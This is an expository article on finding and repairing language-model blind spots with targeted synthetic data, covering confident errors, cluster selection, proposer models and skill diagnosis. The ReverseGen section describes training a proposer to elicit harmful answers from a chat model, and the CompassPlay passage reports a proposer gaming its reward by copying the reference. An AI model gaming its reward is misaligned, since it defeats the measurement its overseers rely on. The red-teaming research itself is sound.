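# Repairing blind spots in language models with targeted synthetic training data

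## What a blind spot is and how a repair proceeds

A blind spot in a machine-learning model is a kind of input that the model repeatedly gets wrong, often while assigning its wrong answer a high probability. Language models, which learn from large bodies of text to write or classify text, can have blind spots even when their average accuracy is high, because an average over thousands of inputs can hide a small group on which nearly every answer is wrong. One way to remove a blind spot is to write new training examples aimed at it and train the model further. The model with the blind spot is called the student. The teacher, which can be a larger language model, a person, or an agent (a program built on a language model that carries out long tasks by itself), studies the student's failures or writes the new examples. Synthetic samples are training examples that a teacher or a program writes,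 rather than examples that people collect from real use.

The strongest current models still have blind spots. Contracts and manuals often give an everyday word a special meaning and define it in only one place. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group and asked models multiple-choice questions without showing them the definitions. GPT-6-astra, an OpenAI model, was wrong on 36.5% of the questions about redefined common words, 12.7% of those about made-up words and 4.2% of those about words in their usual sense. Rarity does not explain the pattern, since the made-up words are the rarest. Putting the source's definition into the prompt is easier than retraining, and it raised the accuracy of another model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, from 70% to 97% across all three kinds of word. Retraining makes more sense when the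 input already contains everything needed for a correct answer and the model still fails.

### Confident errors and clusters of errors

Research on blind spots began with single errors. Suppose a classifier receives an input x whose true label is y, and returns a predicted label ŷ together with a confidence c between 0 and 1. The prediction is an unknown unknown if

ŷ ≠ y and c ≥ τ,

where τ is a threshold that the researcher sets. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, set τ at 0.65, and later work on two-class problems often kept that value. An error with confidence below the threshold is a known unknown: the low score at least warns the user that the answer may be wrong.

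The seven predictions below are invented. They come from an imaginary classifier that sorts sentences from film reviews into positive and negative.

| | Sentence | True label | Predicted label | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A warm and clever film. | positive | positive | 0.98 |
| 2 | Dull from the first scene to the last. | negative | negative | 0.96 |
| 3 | Long, but I stayed awake for most of it. | negative | positive | 0.55 |
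| 4 | I laughed all the way through this funeral drama. | negative | positive | 0.90 |
| 5 | With this cast it should have been a triumph. | negative | positive | 0.94 |
| 6 | This could have been the funniest film of the year. | negative | positive | 0.92 |
| 7 | A sharper script would have made it unforgettable. | negative | positive | 0.89 |

The classifier gets sentence 3 wrong, but without confidence. Sentences 4 to 7 are all unknown unknowns at τ = 0.65. Sentences 5, 6 and 7 each praise a better film that nobody made, a pattern that sentence 4 doesn't share. If the classifier fails on most sentences with this pattern, they form a blind spot.

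Results depend on the chosen threshold. With τ at 0.93, only sentence 5 would count. *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models* (Okutomi, 2026) used a cutoff of 0.8 and measured confidence as the model's self-reported probability of being correct. GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, was asked 532 yes-or-no factual questions. It was wrong on 36.1% of them and wrong with confidence above the cutoff on 21.1%, so more than half of its errors were confident ones.

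A confident error does not by itself show that a model's confidence scores are wrong. Maurer and Bennette (2018), in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, pointed out that a model whose scores are perfectly accurate will still be wrong on 35% of the predictions it makes with confidence 0.65. They therefore proposed looking for overconfidence, the gap between a model's confidence and the share of answers it gets right. The objection seems arithmetically correct to us, and it matters most at a low threshold like 0.65, since a two-class model's confidence in the label it picks is never below 0.5.

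The warning signs are even weaker in chat models. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) examined responses from five open-weight models and found that 75.3% of the wrong answers contained no hedge. Asking again helps only partly. Wu and Xiao took 229 questions that DeepSeek V4 Flash had answered wrongly and drew ten more answers to each. On 93 of the questions, all ten answers repeated the same mistake. On the redefined common words, the model's stated confidence separated wrong answers from right ones slightly worse than chance.

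The clearest definition of a blind spot as a cluster of errors, rather than a single error, comes from work on image classifiers. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson et al., 2022) defines a blind spot as a set of inputs that a person can describe with one concept and on which the model performs much worse than on the rest of the data. For a model f, a dataset D, a subset Ψ and a performance measure p, the condition is p(f, Ψ) ≪ p(f, D \ Ψ). The definition doesn't depend on the model's confidence, so a region full of low-confidence errors also qualifies. Without the requirement of a shared concept, any random handful of errors would count as a blind spot, because its error rate is 100%.

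Plumb and colleagues also pointed out that looking only at a classifier's errors can be misleading. If a classifier is right on 90% of photographs of zebras with people, a search that returns only the 10% it gets wrong would make it seem to fail on all such photographs. Likewise, three failures on "should have been" sentences in the film reviews establish a blind spot only if someone also counts the sentences of that kind that the classifier gets right.

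### The search for unknown unknowns

The idea of searching for a model's confident errors goes back to *Beat the Machine*, by Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, published as a workshop paper in 2011 and a journal article in 2015. Their example was a firm that screens web pages for hate speech so that advertisements do not appear beside it. Less than 0.1% of pages contain hate speech. If the classifier is right 95% of the time on each class, a person drawing pages at random would have to read about 20,000 to find one hateful page that the classifier had missed. In the usual shortcut, active learning, people label the inputs on which the model is least certain, so it tends to miss confident errors.

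Attenberg and colleagues turned the search into a game that paid workers to submit web addresses they expected the classifier to get wrong. The bonus, up to 50 cents, grew with the classifier's confidence in its mistake. For hate speech, 27% of the submissions exposed an error, compared with 9% of pages in a random sample spread evenly over the confidence scores. A new model trained on some of the errors workers had found could classify others from the same pool quite well, which suggests that the original classifier was missing whole areas rather than just isolated cases.

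Lakkaraju and colleagues replaced the players with an algorithm. They traced many confident errors to gaps in the training data. For example, a classifier trained on only black dogs and only white or brown cats may sort by colour and label a white dog a cat. The algorithm divides the confident predictions into groups with similar features and similar confidence. It then selects a limited number of inputs for a person to label, favouring groups where earlier labels revealed errors. The method assumes that confident errors cluster; if they were scattered at random, no search of this kind could beat guessing. To test the method on text, they took 10,000 snippets from film reviews and removed subgroups of the negative ones from the training half.

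A search scored by the number of errors it finds can still leave whole regions of the input space unexplored. Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, noted that the easiest place to find another error is next to the last one. On a set of cat and dog photographs, the policy that scored best by a simple count kept returning nearly identical pictures, mostly of striped tabbies near a cage. Bansal and Weld instead scored a search by how much of the input space its discoveries covered.

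### From finding errors to removing them

These early studies aimed mainly to find blind spots. Attenberg and colleagues ended by asking how to turn unknown unknowns into "known knowns", and Lakkaraju and colleagues suggested retraining the model on the errors a search finds. The simplest way to do that is relabelling, in which a person gives each discovered error its correct label, adds it to the training set and retrains the model. Nobody has to explain the failure or write anything new, and the added examples are real inputs.

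Han, Dong and Demartini, in *Iterative Human-in-the-Loop Discovery of Unknown Unknowns in Image Datasets* (2021), applied this remedy in rounds. They trained an image classifier on three kinds of object and tested it on those three plus three more. In each round they selected the confident predictions most likely to be wrong, added those images with labels to the training set, and retrained the classifier. Its predictions improved, and some unknown unknowns became known unknowns. The latter is a partial success, because the classifier still gets those images wrong but its low confidence lets someone catch the error.

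Relabelling can only use errors that somebody has already found. If a search finds sentences 5 and 6 from the table but not sentence 7, training on those two with the label "negative" may change how the classifier treats "have been" but not how it treats "would have made it unforgettable". In *Beat the Machine*, models trained on the errors that workers found did poorly on the errors from the random sample, and vice versa. This shows that one set of errors can carry little information about another, but it is only suggestive about repair, because the experiment trained new models on each set instead of repairing the original classifier. Writing new samples from a description of the failure is an attempt to get past this limit, and whether it succeeds has to be measured.

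### The repair loop, followed through one error

Most methods follow the same five steps, though their details differ a good deal. The example here is sentence 5, "With this cast it should have been a triumph".

The loop starts when someone runs the student on labelled sentences that it did not train on and collects the ones it gets wrong. Sentence 5 enters the collection with a predicted label of positive, a true label of negative and a confidence of 0.94. Not every apparent failure in such a collection is an error by the student. Qi and Wang (2026), in *When Repair Accuracy Misleads*, audited 100 apparent failures of a model that answers questions about images. They found that 45 were clear errors by the model, 37 had the wrong stored label and 18 were ambiguous.

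Next, the teacher groups the failures or describes them. Comparing sentence 5 with 6 and 7, it might write: "The student labels praise for a film that might have been as praise for the film itself." A description of what a group of failures has in common is called a failure hypothesis. It can be wrong, and even a correct one does not settle where the correction should and should not apply, a problem raised in *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* (2026). For example, "It could not have been funnier" closely resembles sentence 6 but is positive, so the correction for sentence 6 should not apply to it.

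In the third step, the teacher uses the hypothesis to write sentences such as "In better hands, this story might have moved me to tears" and labels them negative. A careful teacher also adds positive examples with similar wording, such as "It could have been a disaster, and I cheered at the end". Without them, the student can reach a low error on the new samples by linking "could have been" to a negative label, which would replace one blind spot with another.

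The next step is retraining, usually by fine-tuning, or further training of an already trained model on a smaller dataset. A common form that needs fewer computing resources is LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, which keeps the original weights (the numbers that training adjusts) fixed. LoRA adds the product BA, up to a scaling factor, to a weight matrix W and trains only the thin matrices B and A. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A with an inner dimension of 32 together hold about 262,000. Qi and Wang used that inner dimension, trained 1.0% of their model's parameters and finished in 4.1 hours on a single graphics processor.

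Training only on sentences like number 5 could make the student worse at handling ordinary reviews. Replay guards against this by mixing earlier or general training data into the repair data. Qi and Wang mixed the two in equal parts. For about two thirds of the replay examples, they used the unrepaired model's own answers as the training target, to keep the student's behaviour close to what it was before. *Programming with Data* (2026) describes a repair loop that also mixes in some of the original training data and starts each round from the same saved copy of the base model.

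The last step is to test the student. Getting sentence 5 right after training on it, or on close copies of it, shows very little. The repair's success depends on whether the student also improves on cases that nobody targeted, and on what it loses elsewhere. For the film reviews, testing for wider improvement requires new sentences about films that might have been, in wording the teacher never used, and perhaps other kinds of indirect criticism. Testing for losses, which researchers call interference, requires ordinary reviews and similarly worded sentences like "It could not have been funnier".

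Qi and Wang found that a repair can fix most of a model's known failures and still lower its accuracy on ordinary questions of the same kind. The model they repaired, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, answered pairs of yes-or-no questions about a picture, and a pair counted only if both answers were right. On failures held back from training, the share of correct pairs rose from 10.0% to 82.8%. They also tested ordinary pairs, drawn without regard to whether the model failed on them. On these, accuracy on spatial relations such as "above" and "below" rose from 66.7% to 96.8%, but accuracy on negation fell from 88.7% to 79.7%, even though the repaired model got 88.9% of the held-back negation failures right. Most of the loss came from negated statements about objects absent from the picture, which were rare in the repair data. A test built only from old failures would largely have missed this loss, because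 the unrepaired model had answered most of those questions correctly.

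## Finding failures and choosing which regions to repair

Testing the student model produces a list of wrong answers, but a teacher model can't write training samples from the list alone. Someone has to group related errors into regions, then work out whether more samples from each region would help. Some regions don't improve with more data, and training on others makes the student worse elsewhere.

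*Targeted Data Generation* (He, Ribeiro and Khani, 2023) presents a method for finding failures in the text classifiers of the time and choosing which to repair. The method divides validation data, labelled examples that the student did not train on, into clusters of similar inputs. The candidates for repair are the clusters on which the student does much worse than on the validation data as a whole. Before anyone writes a new sample, the method tries a version of the repair that takes little effort.

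### A trial repair for each cluster

The trial uses real examples in place of synthetic ones. He and colleagues split a cluster c at random into two halves. They then trained on the student's original training data with the first half mixed in, which turns the student M into a new model, M′. Generalization in Context, or GC, is the accuracy gained on the unseen half, c₂:

GC(c) = Acc(M′, c₂) − Acc(M, c₂)

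Interference in Context, or IC, is the accuracy lost on the whole validation set D:

IC(c) = Acc(M, D) − Acc(M′, D)

Suppose a cluster contains 40 sentences that praise a hypothetical better film, and 20 of them go into training. Of the other 20, the student gets 8 right before the trial and 13 after it, so GC = 0.65 − 0.40 = 0.25. On a validation set of 1,000 sentences, the student's correct answers fall from 930 to 924, so IC = 0.930 − 0.924 = 0.006.

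A GC near zero can mean that the student has already learned what the cluster can teach, or that the cluster is too hard for it. Random clusters should also score near zero, since training on one random set of sentences barely helps the student on another. A high IC can arise when most of a cluster has the same label, because training on it makes the student predict that label more often on all inputs. If IC is negative, the trial improved the student overall.

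To choose between ways of clustering, He and colleagues averaged GC and IC over the clusters with the highest error rates, then picked the clustering with the largest average GC minus average IC. This subtraction gives a point of accuracy on a small cluster the same weight as a point on the whole validation set. In the example above, the difference is 0.244 even though the student gets six fewer sentences right than before. Anyone who cares mainly about overall accuracy would need a separate limit on IC.

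### Drawing the clusters

He and colleagues compared three kinds of clustering. The simplest used general-purpose embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings near each other. The second used representations from the student's second-to-last layer, which grouped sentences that the student processes similarly. The third used the same representations but allowed only one true label per cluster.

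The comparison used two datasets. On SST, the student model BERT-base (2018) classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. On MNLI, the student model RoBERTa-large (2019) decided whether the first sentence in a pair implies the second. The table gives average scores for 35 clusters on SST and 100 on MNLI.

| Basis of the clusters | SST: GC | SST: IC | MNLI: GC | MNLI: IC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
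| Random groups | −0.001 | 0.000 | −0.001 | 0.000 |
| General-purpose embeddings | 0.006 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Student's representations | 0.011 | 0.000 | 0.028 | −0.002 |
| Student's representations plus true labels | 0.132 | 0.193 | 0.043 | 0.002 |

With general-purpose embeddings, the errors fell more or less at random across the clusters, so sentences on similar subjects did not tend to fail together. The student model's representations worked better because they put most of the correct answers together and left a few clusters with many errors.

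Clustering on the student's representations together with the true labels produced clusters that the student classified entirely correctly or entirely incorrectly. On SST, this gave a gain of 0.132 but a larger interference of 0.193. If a cluster contains only negative reviews that the student misclassifies as positive, the student can fix them by predicting "negative" more often, but it will then get positive reviews wrong. He and colleagues therefore used the representations without labels, which gave a gain of only 0.011 on SST but almost no interference.

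On MNLI, their selection rule favours the clusters they rejected, by 0.041 to 0.030. They suspected label imbalance explained the gains there too. The suspicion is reasonable, but it means they chose partly by judgement and not just by the two statistics.

The trial was perhaps most useful on a third dataset, Quora Question Pairs, where the student decides whether two questions are duplicates. Every clustering showed very high interference. When He and colleagues read the clusters, they found similar pairs with contradictory labels. "What makes life worth living?" and "Is life worth it?" were labeled as different questions, while "Why is Deadpool so overrated" and "Is Deadpool overrated" were labeled as duplicates. More samples can't teach a consistent pattern when the existing labels are inconsistent, and pilot repairs brought no tangible benefit. He and colleagues dropped the dataset and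 recommended remedies such as cleaning the data instead.

Repairs can also target label imbalance within a cluster. In *AIA²*, Rao, Han and Huang (2026) clustered training examples by their meaning and the student's predictions, then looked for labels that were rarer in a cluster than in the whole dataset. They used a language model to write new examples with these labels, starting from the examples that were hardest for the student. In a cluster of mostly positive reviews, for example, the language model would add negative ones so that the student does not learn to favour one label.

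Rao and colleagues also tested whether the clusters mattered by replacing them with the same number of random groups. On a set of business reviews, this lowered macro-F1, a score that counts every label equally, from 57.6 to 54.3. Accuracy on the group of reviews where the student did worst fell only slightly, from 80.9% to 80.0%.

A person can also check how errors are grouped. When asked whether London or Montreal is further north, GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, wrongly answered "Montreal". In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) wondered whether the model associates cold places with the north. An algorithm could propose a related question that GPT-5 also got wrong, such as whether someone moving from Ulaanbaatar to Paris should go north or south. A person would then confirm that the two errors belong together.

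Zhang and colleagues tried this on a collection of toxic comments. Their best classifier recognised members of one group of comments with 85.8% accuracy after only 250 human labels out of a possible 12,504. But annotators had defined the groups in advance, so the test measured how few labels an algorithm needs to learn to recognise a known group, which is an easier task than discovering an unknown one.

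### The repairs, and how few examples they rest on

He et al. then repaired two clusters on SST and ten on MNLI. Twelve people took one cluster each and had 90 minutes to label new sentences generated by GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, keeping those that the student model got wrong. Repairing each cluster separately raised average accuracy on unseen members of the clusters from 81.45% to 83.60% for SST and from 60.57% to 65.03% for MNLI. Training on samples pooled from all the clusters raised overall accuracy by 0.55 points on SST and 0.16 on MNLI.

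Other ways of adding data did worse. Paraphrasing the existing members of the MNLI clusters lowered accuracy on those clusters to 53.32% and overall accuracy from 93.46% to 86.45%. On SST, the team also had GPT-3 build on randomly chosen sentences instead of the weak clusters, which left accuracy on the weak clusters at 78.91%, below where it started. Improving the student seems to have required both generating new sentences and targeting the weak clusters.

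However, the clusters are very small. The ten on MNLI averaged 88 pairs each, out of 4,908 test pairs. When each cluster was repaired, accuracy on that cluster rose in five cases, stayed the same in four and fell in one. Every accuracy reported for the most improved cluster is a multiple of 1/31, so it may have held 31 pairs. If so, its rise from 54.84% to 67.74% amounts to four more correct pairs. The overall gains amount to about eight pairs on MNLI and two or three sentences on SST.

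Small clusters make the trial repair unreliable as well. With 436 SST sentences in 35 clusters, an average cluster has about 12 sentences, with about six in its unseen half, so a single sentence changes GC by roughly 0.17. Averaging over many clusters reduces this noise enough to compare kinds of clustering, but the GC of any one cluster remains unreliable.

A significance test gives some protection against flagging a region that scored low by chance. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to name the ability that each test question requires, then groups the abilities into a tree running from broad to narrow. On a set of competition maths problems, GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, correctly answered 75.1% of questions about combinations and arrangements but 49.1% of those that apply trigonometry to geometry. *EvalTree* flags a branch as weak only if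 a binomial test shows that accuracy is significantly below a threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 90% and the student gets 9 of 12 sentences right. A student whose true accuracy is 90% would score that low about 11% of the time, so the test does not flag the cluster. Among 35 clusters of this size, about four would look that weak by chance. If the student gets 90 of 120 right, the percentage is the same, but the probability of scoring that low by chance is below one in a hundred thousand. Zeng and colleagues did not correct for the number of branches tested and left users to allow for it when setting the threshold, so some false alarms are likely.

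### Training a proposer to find failures

Clustering can find a blind spot only if the validation data contains examples of it. *Forewarned is Forearmed* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2024) introduced ReverseGen, which searches more actively by training a second language model, called the proposer, to write queries that the student fails on. The method resembles the game in *Beat the Machine*, with a model in place of the paid workers.

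The proposer first learns to write ordinary queries for the task by producing a fourth from three examples. It then writes many new queries, which the student answers. A task-specific check scores each answer 1 if it is acceptable and 0 if it is not. The proposer's reward depends only on this score, so every failure counts the same, however serious or instructive it is.

Li and colleagues turned the results into pairs, each with a query x⁺ that caused a failure and a query x⁻ that did not. They trained the proposer on these pairs with direct preference optimization, a method that makes preferred text more likely and rejected text less likely. The loss for one pair is

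L = −log σ( β log [P(x⁺|z) / P₀(x⁺|z)] − β log [P(x⁻|z) / P₀(x⁻|z)] ).

z is the prompt with the three example queries, P is the proposer's probability for a query, and P₀ is the probability under a copy of the proposer frozen at the start of the round. σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The constant β, set to 0.1, controls how closely the proposer stays to the copy. The loss falls when the proposer becomes more likely than the copy to write x⁺ and less likely to write x⁻. After up to three rounds, the student trains on the proposer's queries with suitable answers.

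ReverseGen was very good at finding safety failures in its student Vicuna-7b, a chat model from 2023. A failure was an answer that a separate classifier judged harmful. With Llama-2-7b as the proposer, the share of queries that caused a failure rose from 5.36% after the practice stage to 87.77% after three rounds. Against a more carefully trained student, Llama-2-7b-chat, the share reached only 8.47%. Meanwhile, a score for how much the queries differed from earlier ones fell from 35.37 to 2.35, so this proposer was mostly producing familiar material.

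Learning from failures had a smaller effect on the repair. When Li and colleagues retrained Vicuna on the queries with safe answers, its safety failure rate (the share of test prompts meant to provoke an unwanted behaviour that succeed) fell from 10.94% to 0.66%, averaged over three test sets. Queries from a proposer that had practised but never learned from failures lowered the rate to 2.17%. Li and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of ordinary helpful data, but did not report a false positive rate, the share of harmless prompts on which the repaired model is wrongly defensive.

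The honesty experiment aimed to make the student less confident when it was likely to be wrong. A multiple-choice question counted as a failure if the student's ten answers to it varied a lot, and the student then learned to add "I am unsure" to its answer. The score was average precision, which is high when right answers have more confidence than wrong ones. Training on 2,448 human-written questions gave 0.701, and the same number of questions from ReverseGen gave 0.703 with lower accuracy. The paper's headline gain of 8.84% is the relative rise from 0.701 to 0.763, achieved with 10,000 synthetic questions. Training on 10,000 questions from a proposer that had only been through its practice stage gave 0.729, so nearly half of the gain did not depend on the search for failures.

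In maths, training on failure-inducing questions gave almost no benefit over training on questions from the practice stage alone. On GSM-Plus, a set of altered school problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 59.31% with the failure-inducing questions and 59.00% with the practice-stage questions. On GSM8K, the original school problems, the model scored slightly lower with the failure-inducing questions, at 80.93% against 81.44%.

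The reward is a likely weakness, because a question with no correct answer earns the proposer as much as a fair one that the student gets wrong. One published example gives two cubic functions f and g and asks for f(g(x)). All four of the proposer's answer options are cubic, but the correct result has degree nine. The student's ten answers were scattered across the options, so the question counted as a good one. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o mini remove invalid questions before training and added a "None" option for any that remained, but a filter like this removes only the flaws it detects.

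In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how question validity declines when a model trains on its own questions for several rounds. They studied R-Zero, a system that rewards its question writer most when half of the student's answers agree. GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, judged 76.5% of the questions valid in the first round but only 39.5% in the fifth. R-Zero then keeps only questions with a middling level of agreement, which lowered the valid share to 27.6%. A student's answers to a broken question often disagree, so a filter that selects for disagreement keeps such questions.

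The invalid questions made training less effective. Li, Huang and colleagues trained the same model on two sets of 1,273 questions. The sets shared 766 valid questions, and the other 507 were invalid in one set and repaired in the other. The model averaged 49.91 on seven maths benchmarks after training with the repaired questions and 46.54 with the invalid ones. Many questions also repeated the same problem in different words. Three types of problem made up 59.5% of a sample of 200 questions from the fifth round, and R-Zero's repetition check, which compares wording, split the largest type into 22 clusters.

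Even valid questions of equal difficulty can differ in their value for training. GC measures that value by retraining the student, which would be too slow for thousands of separate questions. *CompassPlay* (2026) estimates it with less computation. It compares the direction in which training on a proposed task would move the student's weights with the direction that would help on a small reference set. The proposer's reward is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when the directions match and 0 when they are unrelated. In experiments with a 7-billion-parameter coding model, this reward beat one based on difficulty alone by 1.5 points on coding and 2.7 on maths.

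A proposer can also exploit this reward by copying the reference. In a theorem-proving version, the proposer could see the reference theorem, and at one point 96% of its eligible proposals were near copies of it. Multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty reduced the copying.

### Inferring missing skills from wrong answers

A student model can get very different questions wrong for the same reason. If it handles dates badly, it may fail questions about a train timetable and a loan repayment, which clustering by similarity could easily put in different groups. In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for the missing skill instead. Their method, KITE, needs only a record of which training questions the student got right, comparable to the failure rates that some methods record during reinforcement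 learning.

Training on ordinary synthetic data can widen the gap between a model's strengths and weaknesses. After such training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct improved on GSM8K at skills it already had, such as handling money, but got worse at weak ones, such as algebra and scheduling.

KITE borrows a model from educational testing called DINA. A language model first tags each question with the skills it requires. DINA treats a skill as either mastered or missing and assumes that a question needs all of its skills. If the student has mastered every one, it answers correctly with probability 1 − s, where s is the chance of a slip. If any is missing, it answers correctly only by a lucky guess, with probability g. For question j this gives

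Pr(correct) = (1 − s)^η · g^(1 − η),

where η is 1 if the student has all the required skills and 0 otherwise. Luo and colleagues set both s and g to 0.1.

Suppose the student correctly answers a question on percentages but misses one that needs both percentages and dates. Each skill starts with a 50% chance of being mastered. The probability of these two results is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 if the student has mastered percentages but not dates. It is 0.09 in each of the other three cases, where the student has mastered both skills, only dates, or neither. The total is 1.08, so the estimated chance that the student has mastered percentages is 0.90 / 1.08, or 83%. For dates it is 0.18 / 1.08, or 17%. Counting errors would give a 50% failure rate on percentages, while DINA attributes the error mainly to dates.

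KITE turns each weak skill into a short description, a simple kind of failure hypothesis, from which the student writes new questions. In each round, KITE generates 2,000 candidates and keeps 500. To choose them, it samples ten answers to each question and measures how much their meanings differ, giving more weight to answers to which the student assigns higher probability. It drops the 20% of questions with the least disagreement and the 20% with the most, on the theory that the student has little to learn from the first group and that the second is still too hard. GPT-5-mini verifies the answers before training. The filter is a substitute for GC that takes less computation, but it doesn't guarantee that a question is sound, because broken questions can also cause moderate disagreement.

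After five rounds, KITE had the highest average over four reasoning benchmarks for each of the five small models tested. Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 43.45 to 45.23, compared with 44.55 after training on the human-written data alone. Without the skill diagnosis, KITE scored 43.2, slightly below the model's starting score. *CDS* (2025) introduced an earlier method that also finds weak areas of knowledge and writes data for them, but without KITE's filter. It scored 44.57 in the same comparison, practically the same as training on the human-written data alone, so diagnosis was not enough by itself.

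These differences are small, and Luo and colleagues consider only the GSM8K gains clearly larger than random variation. No expert checked the skill tags, which is another weakness. Luo and colleagues also did not repeat the diagnosis after training with KITE, so it is unknown whether the skills KITE targeted are the ones that improved.

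## Describing failures in words before writing new samples

A teacher model can write new samples by imitating the student's errors, or it can first describe what went wrong and write samples from that description. A person can read and dispute a written failure hypothesis, and the samples it leads to can look nothing like the original error. The risk is that a plausible description has little to do with why the student failed.

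Lippmann, Spaan and Yang (2025), in *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models*, tried this on the confident errors of text classifiers. They gave the same job to paid crowdworkers and to GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, so the study also compares the two. The models are old, but the method and the problems in measuring its success are still relevant.

### Abstraction and extrapolation

Most of the errors in the study came from an attack, a program that makes small changes to a text until the student's answer changes. If the student was right about the original text and the changes preserve its meaning, the new answer is wrong. The study used the common threshold of 0.65 for unknown unknowns. Lippmann and colleagues read 100 randomly chosen altered texts and found that the true label had not changed in any of them.

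The teacher compares the original text with the altered one and suggests what misled the student, such as the meaning, the grammar or a particular word. Lippmann and colleagues call this step abstraction because the explanation should also apply to other errors in the same blind spot. In one example, the attack replaces "sad" with "dejected", and the student labels "I'm honestly so dejected" as positive with confidence 0.94. The hypothesis is that the student is sensitive to less common words.

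In extrapolation, the teacher starts from the existing hypothesis and proposes a different pattern that might also cause errors. This is meant to find undiscovered blind spots, which relabelling cannot do. The teacher then writes a new sample in the style of the dataset for each hypothesis and labels it. Human teachers worked only from other people's hypotheses, while GPT-3.5 worked only from its own.

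The method has two gaps. The abstraction prompt contains only one pair of texts, so GPT-3.5 bases its hypothesis about a whole cluster of errors on just one of them. The method also doesn't include running the student on new sentences to test the hypothesis. Testing matters most for extrapolation, because a guess about an undiscovered blind spot may describe something the student already handles well.

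### From "haphazard" to "thoughtless"

The paper illustrates the whole process with one film review. The reviewer complains that a director named Wood uses footage of highways, planes and soldiers in a "haphazard" manner. The attack changed "haphazard" to "thoughtless", and the student misclassified the review, although it is negative with either word. The table paraphrases how a crowdworker and GPT-3.5 interpreted this error.

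| Step | Crowdworker | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Abstraction | "Haphazard" can be intentional, while "thoughtless" suggests unwillingness more than lack of ability. | The new adjective may change how the director's skill comes across. |
| Sample from the abstraction | The scenes feel slapped together by a director who had the skill but didn't bother. | The film had potential, but the director's use of stock footage feels thoughtless. |
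| Extrapolation | Other swaps, such as "evil" for "bad", could also cause errors. | The word "hypocrite" may cause errors, because viewers may disagree about whether it fits. |
| Sample from the extrapolation | The computer effects were "straight up evil" and ruined the film. | The hero of an invented film preaches loyalty and secretly betrays his friends. |

The crowdworker's abstraction describes a difference in meaning, and the sample builds on it. GPT-3.5's abstraction contains little beyond the fact that an adjective changed, though its sample is a reasonable negative review.

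The extrapolations are weaker. The crowdworker's swap of "bad" for "evil" only introduces a near-synonym, so it hardly departs from the original pattern. The same is true of the extrapolation from "dejected" to "despairing". GPT-3.5 strays too far from the original pattern. "Hypocrite" does not occur in the published part of the review, and the sample describes a character's behaviour without making clear whether the film is any good. With a negative label, it might teach the student that films about hypocrites are bad. The prompt may be partly responsible, since the printed version for extrapolation has no place for the two texts. Unless the conversation carried them over, GPT-3.5 had only the earlier hypothesis to work from.

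### The experiment and its main result

Lippmann and colleagues used three tasks with two possible answers each. The student model had to determine whether two sentences mean the same thing (MRPC), whether a film review is positive or negative (IMDB), or whether a sentence contains the answer to a question (QNLI). The students were BERT, with 110 million parameters, and Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model that they fine-tuned with LoRA.

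They also used two attacks. TextFooler replaces words with near-synonyms, and DeepWordBug misspells words by changing individual characters. Three tasks, two students and two attacks make twelve settings. In each, they attacked the validation data to find confident errors, had the teachers write samples, and retrained the student with those samples added. They then attacked the test data and counted the confident errors.

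Half of the new samples came from abstraction and half from extrapolation. Together they equalled 2% of the original training set, or 73 samples for MRPC, 500 for IMDB and 2,095 for QNLI. The 168 crowdworkers received two worked examples, but GPT-3.5 received none because examples tended to make its samples too similar to one another. For comparison, Lippmann and colleagues retrained the student on the same number of relabelled errors.

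The table shows the average fall in confident errors, calculated from the paper's counts.

| | Relabelling | GPT-3.5 as teacher | Crowdworkers as teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 6.2% | 27.7% | 43.7% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 8.1% | 23.8% | 18.7% |
| QNLI (questions) | 9.6% | 18.8% | 2.6% |
| Average of the twelve settings | 8.0% | 23.4% | 21.7% |
| All errors added together | 9.8% | 22.4% | 15.4% |

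The reported averages differ. The preprint, Lippmann, Spaan and Yang (2024), gave a fall of 22.37% with GPT-3.5 and 15.78% with people, compared with 11.10% for BERT and 7.08% for Llama 2 after relabelling. The introduction to the published paper and Lippmann's doctoral dissertation, *Synthetic Data for Robust Language Modeling* (2026), repeat the first two figures. But the results section of the published paper gives 23.43% with GPT-3.5 and 21.68% with people, which match the average of the twelve settings.

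The counts did not change between the two versions. The preprint's figures are close to those obtained by pooling the errors from all tasks before taking a percentage. QNLI supplies 45% of the errors, and people did worst there, so pooling makes people look worse. Both teachers beat relabelling by either calculation, but the size of GPT-3.5's lead over people, large or slight, depends on how much weight each task gets.

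The paper reports one figure per setting, with no range over repeated training runs. The largest improvement came from the crowdworkers' samples for BERT on MRPC, where confident errors under TextFooler fell from 952 to 418. The repair added only 73 samples, and without repeated runs it is hard to know how much of the drop was due to chance.

### People and GPT-3.5 as teachers

People did better than GPT-3.5 in all four MRPC settings and worse in all four QNLI settings. Lippmann and colleagues attribute this to familiarity. Most people can judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, but several participants did not fully understand the QNLI task. Checks for careless answers did not exclude them because they had made an honest effort. In one setting, BERT under TextFooler, their samples increased the student's confident errors, the study's main measure, from 1,923 to 2,028.

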